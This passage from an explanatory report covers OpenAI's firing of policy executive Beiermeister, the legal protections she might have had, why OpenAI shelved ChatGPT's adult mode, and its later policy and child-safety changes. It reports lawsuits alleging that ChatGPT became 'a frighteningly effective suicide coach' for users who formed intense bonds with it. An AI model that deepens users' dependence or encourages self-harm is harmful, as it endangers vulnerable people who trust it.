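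California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, comes closer to her situation. It covers employees in every industry and protects internal reports, so she would not have had to go to a regulator or a newspaper to be protected. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the report discloses a violation of the law, but can still be protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

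The statute therefore does not protect an objection to a lawful product feature. If Beiermeister told her superiors that erotic conversations would make some adults dependent on ChatGPT, she was warning of harm, not reporting a crime. LawAI contrasts California with New York, where the law can also protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Even there, she would have had to show that the danger from adult mode was specific enough.

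Her reported concern about the guardrails against child exploitation content might have been different. If she told her manager that the company was breaking a particular child-protection law, and had evidence of it, she was probably making a protected report, but if she said only that the filters were weak and should be improved before launch, she was giving ordinary professional advice. The published paraphrases of her objections are too short to show which of these she came closer to. They also identify the people she told only as "colleagues", and the statute requires a report to someone with authority over the employee or the power to investigate or correct the violation.

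If she had made a protected report, the rules on proof would have helped her. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. California's general whistleblower law shifts the burden in a similar way. If she had shown that the report probably contributed, OpenAI would have had to prove more than the existence of a complaint. It would have had to prove that it would have dismissed her over the complaint even without the report.

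Other employment laws apply whether or not adult mode was lawful. Federal civil rights law and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbid employers to fire someone because of their sex. Beiermeister could have had a claim under these laws if OpenAI had treated her more harshly than men facing similar accusations. The same laws protected her male colleague. State and federal law also protect people who take certain kinds of medical and family leave, though an employer may still fire them for an unrelated reason. It is not known whether Beiermeister's leave qualified for this protection.

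### No lawsuit or settlement on record

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Beiermeister suing OpenAI or settling with it. Neither side appears to have added anything of substance to its February statements. Her Founders Fund biography lists her time as a vice president at OpenAI without mentioning how it ended.

The silence is not good evidence for either account. She may have decided that a lawsuit would take too much time or money, or that her objections had no legal protection. The two sides could also have reached a confidential agreement or gone to private arbitration, though nothing published indicates this. She may also still have time to sue, since California allows two years or more for many employment claims.

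A lawsuit against another AI company gives some idea of what one by Beiermeister might have involved. In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County. Kim alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders that the chatbot Grok posed discrimination and public safety risks, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), drafted by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, includes claims of retaliation under section 1102.5 and wrongful termination in violation of public policy. These remain allegations, but such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and its managers to testify under oath. Beiermeister's firing has produced no such evidence.

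## Why did OpenAI shelve adult mode after she had left?

OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely on 26 March 2026, less than three months after it fired Beiermeister. It said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding whether to release the feature. The Financial Times, which broke the story, also reported objections from staff and investors and trouble training the model. Most of those details come from unnamed sources, and other outlets mostly repeat the newspaper's report.

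### The council of advisers

In January 2026, OpenAI's executives briefed the company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI about adult mode. The meeting "got heated", according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026).

OpenAI had introduced the council on 14 October 2025, hours before Altman announced adult mode. Its members mostly study how technology affects mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who researches young people's use of social media, and David Mohr of Northwestern University, who works on digital treatments for depression and anxiety. Another member, Robert Ross, is a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation. The council had eight members at the time of the January meeting, but a June 2026 version of OpenAI's page lists six.

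OpenAI asked the council to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. For example, it had consulted individual members on which parental controls to build first and how to word an alert to a worried parent. But the company said "We remain responsible for the decisions we make" and kept the final say, so the council could not write rules or block a release.

The council also had little chance to advise on erotica before Altman promised it. When OpenAI announced the council, its members had met once, for an introduction to the teams working on ChatGPT and Sora, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

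In January all eight council members opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Engadget. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access adult mode. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead despite their concerns, so the executives were apparently not asking for advice on whether to proceed.

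One adviser said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing cases in which people had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. In a lawsuit over the death of a user named Austin, the plaintiffs similarly allege that ChatGPT went from a resource to a confidante and finally "a frighteningly effective suicide coach", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

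The adviser presumably meant that sexual intimacy would deepen such attachments and give the chatbot more influence over someone in crisis. This is plausible, but ChatGPT was not supposed to write erotica when those users died, so the cases are better evidence about attachment than about sexual content. The council also had no specialist in suicide prevention.

Beiermeister probably had no part in the meeting, since OpenAI dismissed her early that month and no published account places her there.

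### From a delay to an indefinite hold

OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the meeting. In early March it dropped its plan to launch in the first quarter and did not set a new date. The journalist Alex Heath reported this first, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. OpenAI said it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent, personal and proactive. In the full statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, the company said it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

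The Decoder reports that OpenAI also acknowledged internal concerns and technical challenges but said adult mode was still coming. Later in March, the Journal revealed the council's opposition and the 12% misclassification rate, so the public learned of the January meeting only after the delay.

After a Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that adult mode was "on hold" with no clear timeline, according to Business Today (2026). Staff had already been debating whether to scrap it. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI had "nothing further to add" when the news agency AFP asked for more. Some news outlets ran headlines announcing that OpenAI had abandoned or dropped adult mode, which goes further than the company's statement, since OpenAI could still resume a project that is on hold.

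### Staff and investors

Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their departure and that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". This was probably not Beiermeister, because Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* refers to the person as "he" and describes someone who chose to leave.

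This is good evidence that others at OpenAI besides Beiermeister opposed adult mode, but weaker evidence that their opposition caused the decision to shelve it, because OpenAI had kept building the feature despite employees' warnings.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). But Altman had reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers at the time, so even a million more would have increased the total by only 2%.

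The scandal over Grok made the possible losses easier to picture. Grok had generated child sexual abuse material, and users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent after xAI issued a fix. This "spooked" investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Adult mode would have been limited to text, which made a scandal over images less likely, but that might not have done much to reassure investors worried about bad publicity.

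OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. In the week it shelved adult mode, it told investors in a financial document that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business. The Next Web counted at least eight such suits. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school said he would look at the shelving first as "a pure business decision". He thought it was a bad time to alarm potential investors with legal or political uncertainty.

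The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI had told its advisers it would go ahead without their support but needed investors' money. However, the published accounts do not name the investors, date their objections, or quote an executive who changed course because of them.

### Trouble with the model and with age checks

OpenAI called the project "Citron mode" internally. Its models had been trained to avoid explicit sexual content, and engineers had to teach them to write it for some users while still refusing everything OpenAI prohibited. This was harder than the engineers expected. When they trained models on datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

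A language model learns themes as well as vocabulary from its training text. If some of the erotic stories in a dataset are about siblings, the model may reproduce that relationship in a new story. Engineers can remove such stories before training, but they might miss a long story that mentions the relationship only once. They can also screen the model's replies, but a strict screen would block some harmless text, such as an adult's account of surviving abuse.

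Two unnamed people described these problems to the Financial Times, and they may be the same two who described the investors' doubts. But their account is specific, and it fits the Journal's earlier report of trouble blocking prohibited scenes. OpenAI had also acknowledged technical challenges, so these problems are one of the best-supported explanations for the delay. They are less convincing as the whole reason for an indefinite hold, because the engineers could have kept working towards a later date.

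The evidence on age checks is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's age prediction was wrong more than 10% of the time, close to the Journal's figure for minors treated as adults. Axios reports that the company was worried about minors accessing erotic content, but does not identify its source, and OpenAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

It is also unclear how far adult mode would have relied on age prediction. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that ChatGPT's app code included planned age verification for Citron mode, but companies often change unreleased code. OpenAI may have had little choice but to verify ages in some places, because several American states have passed or proposed laws that require platforms to do so before showing users adult material.

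### The week OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March, two days before the news about adult mode, OpenAI announced it was shutting down its video app, Sora. It had also scaled back Instant Checkout, which let people shop inside ChatGPT. The company said it wanted to focus on core productivity tools such as coding assistants and drop what it called "side quests". It was planning a "super app" built around ChatGPT.

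This is the best-sourced of the reported causes, because OpenAI gave a version of it on the record in early March and again at the end of the month. The closure of Sora also makes it more believable. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal involving Sora, and the deal collapsed after the shutdown. OpenAI is unlikely to have given up that investment just to have a polite excuse for dropping erotica.

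But adult mode was a text setting in an existing product, unlike Sora, which used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it brought in. Shelving adult mode would mainly have freed the time of the people training and testing it. OpenAI was planning to double its workforce to around 8,000, according to TechSpot, so it could probably have found the staff if executives had still wanted the feature badly enough. The change of strategy probably made adult mode easier to drop, but the safety problems and the risk to the company's reputation help explain why OpenAI shelved this particular project.

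### The research OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and attachment to AI. In October, Altman had been confident that the company could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". After promising the feature, OpenAI now wanted evidence first, which is close to what Steven Adler had demanded. The proposed research was about emotional attachment, which was also the council's main worry. This suggests the advisers had some influence in the end, even though they could not stop the project in January.

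Useful research would take a long time. Researchers could randomly assign adult volunteers to an explicit or an ordinary chatbot, then compare their loneliness, hours of use and time spent with friends over a year or more. Comparing people who already use erotic chatbots with people who don't would be quicker, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out the chatbots. Nobody could ethically run the randomised trial on teenagers, the group many critics worried about most.

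Even a finished study may not settle what the company should do. In 2025, OpenAI and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published troubling findings about heavy users of ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some of their colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company did not pursue the idea until months later, after reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

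Published accounts of OpenAI's statement include no timetable or study design for the research, and don't specify what result would lead the company to launch or cancel adult mode. The research may be a genuine condition for release, but it could also be a convenient explanation for a decision OpenAI made mainly for commercial reasons.

### Did her objections prevail?

Beiermeister opposed the launch, and it did not happen. Her reported concerns about harm to users, exploitation content and minors' access also match much of what went wrong.

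This is good evidence that she judged the product well, but not that she persuaded anyone. No published account attributes the decision to her or to the product policy team. OpenAI continued with adult mode for nearly three months after dismissing her and was still promising it in early March. By then the council, other employees and investors had raised objections of their own. The investors mainly objected that the feature would earn too little to justify the risk, which is not among her reported concerns.

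Beiermeister may have had some influence that the public record does not show. Colleagues who heard her warnings could have repeated them after she left, or used them when testing the model. Her dismissal also brought bad publicity. In February, TechRadar wrote that Altman's promise of a safe adult mode was "at risk of looking hollow", partly because OpenAI had fired a critic of the plan. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Axios that public pressure over child safety and mental health had kept growing since October. But Ji did not mention Beiermeister, and the lawsuits and the Grok scandal would have created much of that pressure anyway.

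### Adult mode since March

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that OpenAI has launched adult mode or set a new date for it. In September, however, A Crítica still described the company as studying a way to offer more adult conversations to users over 18.

Demand has not disappeared. About one in five American adults have chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, according to Brigham Young University research cited by Axios. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that large companies such as OpenAI would leave erotica to smaller, more entrepreneurial ones. If Follows is right, shelving adult mode will have done more to protect OpenAI's reputation than to protect people who want an erotic chatbot, because they may turn to services that attract less scrutiny.

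In August, OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version that is supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested the teen version's guardrails and found that they were not working as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). So even when OpenAI correctly identifies a user as a teenager, it cannot yet guarantee the protection it would need before offering erotica to adults.

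## What has happened to the team and its rules since January 2026?

OpenAI has not publicly named a successor to Beiermeister. Companies often fill posts at this level without a press release, so someone may already hold the job. Eleven months after OpenAI fired her, the product policy team still exists under the same name and has kept hiring, but its place in the company is not public.

### The line of command

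Ann O'Leary became vice president of global policy in January 2026, but she did not replace Beiermeister. O'Leary's post covers public policy, and Jenner & Block, the law firm she left, described it as a "newly created role" in *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), whereas Beiermeister's post already existed. The firm was in a position to know, since O'Leary had worked there and OpenAI was one of its clients.

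In July 2025, Brian Fuller placed the team in OpenAI's strategy organisation, which is the last public description of where it reports. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, moved to special projects, reporting directly to Altman, and two other top executives took leave for health reasons, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). These moves would have changed the team's reporting line only if the strategy organisation reported to one of the three, and OpenAI has not said whether it did.

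In June 2026, Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, told Axios that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. The team covers the company's policy on the most capable AI models and its "internal governance", according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Internal governance could include who approves a launch, but nothing published shows that Ball's team took over any of product policy's work.

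In July, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Headlines about Beiermeister's firing had also called her a safety executive, but she had held a different job. The change probably gave some of product policy's closest partners a new boss.

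### New staff and new jobs

On paper, the product policy team's responsibilities did not shrink after OpenAI fired Beiermeister. About seven weeks later, OpenAI advertised for someone to strengthen the team's "operational backbone". The advertisement, *Program Manager, Product Policy* (2026), offered a salary of $261,000 to $335,000 and still described the team as responsible for everything from drafting the policies to enforcing them. In July, OpenAI's advertisement for a youth policy manager, *Product Policy* (2026), gave the same description. The only notable difference was that it listed Codex instead of Sora, which OpenAI had closed.

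In an undated advertisement for an *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, OpenAI describes the team's policies as shaping how its technology is "built and used", and mentions guidance for research as well as for products. This could mean that the team's role has grown, or just that a different manager wrote the advertisement.

The scientist would study how AI affects well-being, social connection and human decision-making, using data from OpenAI's products and randomised experiments. OpenAI said in March that it lacked such evidence about erotic chats and emotional attachment. No source connects the job with adult mode, but the person who gets it would be well placed to produce that evidence. Another undated OpenAI advertisement, *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships*, is for someone to bring independent experts into "product and policy decisions". The well-being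 council's experience in January suggests that this work might need a full-time manager.

The team has also gained at least two specialists. According to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*, John Buckley joined to lead child safety policy. He had been head of child rights and safety at the LEGO Group and worked on child safety at Google and YouTube. Brian Fishman, who previously ran Facebook's work against terrorist and extremist organisations, joined to stop people from using AI for violence or political manipulation. The article is undated, but Buckley praised the Under-18 Principles in the Model Spec, so OpenAI probably hired him after publishing them in December 2025.

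People Matters calls Buckley a leadership hire, but he is responsible for one subject within product policy. The article does not describe either man as head of the team.

### The Usage Policies of 20 November 2026

OpenAI published revised Usage Policies on 21 October 2026, and they took effect 30 days later. The table compares their clauses on sexual content and minors with those in the October 2025 version.

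| Subject | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual material for adults | No general ban | No general ban |
| Sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Ban | Same ban, same words |
| Child sexual abuse material | Ban, whether or not AI generated any of it | Same ban |
| Grooming | Ban | Ban now also names sextortion and other abusive conduct |
| Sexualising children | Ban in the opening sentence | Separate item in the list |
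| Other support for abuse or exploitation | No separate item | New catch-all ban |
| Sexual or violent role-play involving minors | Ban | Same ban |
| Showing minors graphic sexual or violent content | Ban | Same ban |
| Unhealthy dieting and body shaming | Ban | Same ban |
| Dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods | Two items | One item, on promoting or facilitating either |

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says the company "clarified" protections for children and teenagers, which fairly describes the change. Sextortion means threatening to publish someone's intimate pictures unless they pay or send more. A criminal who asked ChatGPT to write such a threat to a fifteen-year-old would already have broken the older rules against threats and against exploiting minors. The update's catch-all clause covers people who don't make abuse images or groom anyone, such as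 a man who wants help hiding a collection of such images from the police. He would probably have broken the old rules too, but a reviewer can now cite a clause that fits his case.

OpenAI changed the layout of its rules more than their substance. It used to put abuse images and diet tips in one list, but now has one list for the sexual abuse and exploitation of children and another for teenagers' use of its products. The separation makes sense because the two call for different responses. Someone who grooms a child should be reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, while a chatbot that encourages a teenager to skip meals needs better training.

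The text on sexual content for adults is identical in both versions of the Usage Policies. OpenAI shelved adult mode between the two versions, but this didn't change the policies because they had never prohibited it.

Most of the new text is about other subjects. OpenAI specified the ways customers may not use its models' output to train competing models, such as having ChatGPT grade a rival model's answers. It also specified which high-stakes actions need human review. For instance, a landlord may not let software built on ChatGPT reject tenants unless a person checks the decision. OpenAI also added its existing principles for national security work, with a requirement that police and intelligence uses get OpenAI's approval first.

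### Approval for services that pass on access

Since 20 November, businesses have needed OpenAI's approval before giving other people direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives model routers and AI gateways as examples. A router holds accounts with several AI companies and forwards each customer's request to whichever model the customer picks or the software selects as best. A gateway does something similar for a company's own staff and programs.

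An app that only uses a model to run its own features does not need this approval. For example, a recipe website that uses GPT to suggest a dinner from the contents of a fridge is exempt, though it must still follow the rest of the Usage Policies. A website that sells customers a text box for asking GPT anything would presumably need approval.

Intermediaries weaken enforcement because OpenAI may see only the router's account, not the person using it. A fraudster banned from ChatGPT could sign up with a router and keep using the same model. Approved providers therefore have to apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns and align their enforcement with OpenAI's, according to EconoTimes.

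In 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval and relied on monitoring them afterwards. The rule partly reverses that change by bringing back advance review for the businesses OpenAI can monitor least well. OpenAI also reserves the right to exempt chosen partners from some of its restrictions, after considering the partner, the use and the safeguards. Whoever makes these decisions has real power over customers, but the Usage Policies identify the decision-maker only as "OpenAI".

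### Weapons and past attacks

On 30 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the restriction applies to teenage accounts with no sign of violent intent.

If an adult's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT becomes more guarded with information that the user could misuse. OpenAI is "working to apply those stricter limits" to anyone it predicts is under 18, with or without warning signs, according to a company post quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). For example, if a sixteen-year-old and a thirty-year-old both ask how a burglar might get past a home alarm, the adult could get a detailed answer for securing a house, while the teenager might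 get only general advice.

So age prediction now affects much more than sexual content. OpenAI says it has strengthened the system, which once treated 12% of minors as adults. If it still did, those teenagers would get the adult answer about the alarm.

Some of the new limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", OpenAI says. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will give vaguer answers about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, even if other websites give the facts. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. People can still ask about the effects on victims and about warning signs.

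This is in tension with Altman's principle of treating adults like adults. A good argument for the rule is that a chatbot can collect scattered public details into a single plan-like account in seconds, which saves a would-be attacker a lot of work. One could still object that withholding public information achieves little, but OpenAI evidently thinks the added protection is worth some inconvenience to researchers.

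ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). The company is working on a similar alert for pauses.

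OpenAI said in the same post that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country, and no count of arrests or charges. The number shows that OpenAI makes referrals regularly, but not whether they prevent violence.

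In one of the two cases OpenAI linked to, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had referred the user to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal if they encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction.

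OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. This partly meets Steven Adler's request for regular figures on mental health. But as Rijo notes, the company has not committed to particular measurements, such as the number of bans or the error rate of age prediction. If the reports omit these, readers will have little way to tell whether the rules work.

### The child-safety measures of 16 November

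The main item in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* is software that detects images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it is the first widely available tool of its kind that also indicates whether AI may have made the image.

A classifier can find abusive images that hash-matching misses because nobody has catalogued them, but it makes more mistakes. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new classifier would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%, and reviewers would have about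 480 fewer non-abusive images to check.

Results from three early users measure different things, so they can't be compared or combined into a single accuracy rate. At fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children.

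OpenAI has also changed how it treats people who use ChatGPT to look for such material. They now see a warning that explains the consequences and directs them to help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses their access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, although they can still reach specialist support. Repeat offenders face longer restrictions, and eventually a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI had previously said that a warning did not by itself suspend an account. The pause adds a penalty between a warning and a ban, and the offer of help may stop some people before they do worse. OpenAI developed the approach with charities including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which works to prevent child sexual abuse.

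OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. A tip from a gaming platform about a man who approaches children there could now lead OpenAI to check how he uses ChatGPT.

The November measures only partly address Beiermeister's reported worry about exploitation content. An image classifier doesn't help with written role-play, so OpenAI still depends on the model's training and whatever text monitoring it has to handle that.

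### Who wrote the new rules

OpenAI issued all of these changes in the company's name, and no published account credits the product policy team with any of them. The team probably wrote much of the revised Usage Policies, because developing them is its stated job. But OpenAI's page *Transparency and content moderation* credits "integrity and safety teams" with refining its policies. The limits on weapons answers are instructions for the model, so the model policy team would normally be involved. Buckley's and Fishman's responsibilities closely match the November and October announcements, but it is unclear whether either arrived in time to work on them.

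The new rules are good evidence that OpenAI kept writing rules after it dismissed Beiermeister, and that it wrote stricter ones in some areas. They aren't evidence of whether product policy staff can block a launch, because each change either covers what users may do or restricts a product already on the market. No public account since January describes product policy staff trying to stop a new product.

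### Lawsuits and outside tests

On 14 October 2026, a week before OpenAI published the revised Usage Policies, eight state attorneys general sued the company over harm to children and other users. Published rules can help the company in such a case as evidence that it took the dangers seriously, but they can also hurt it, because they are promises that a state can compare with what the product does. Six days before the suit, Common Sense Media had called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A stricter written rule would not answer that criticism unless the product did better in the next round of tests.

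The suit may have hurried some of the autumn's announcements, but it can't explain all of them. OpenAI must have started on the image classifier well before mid-October, since it had trained the software with outside help and other companies had tried it by 16 November. OpenAI was also under pressure before the suit. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August with a promise of additional safety protections, it already faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, including deaths.
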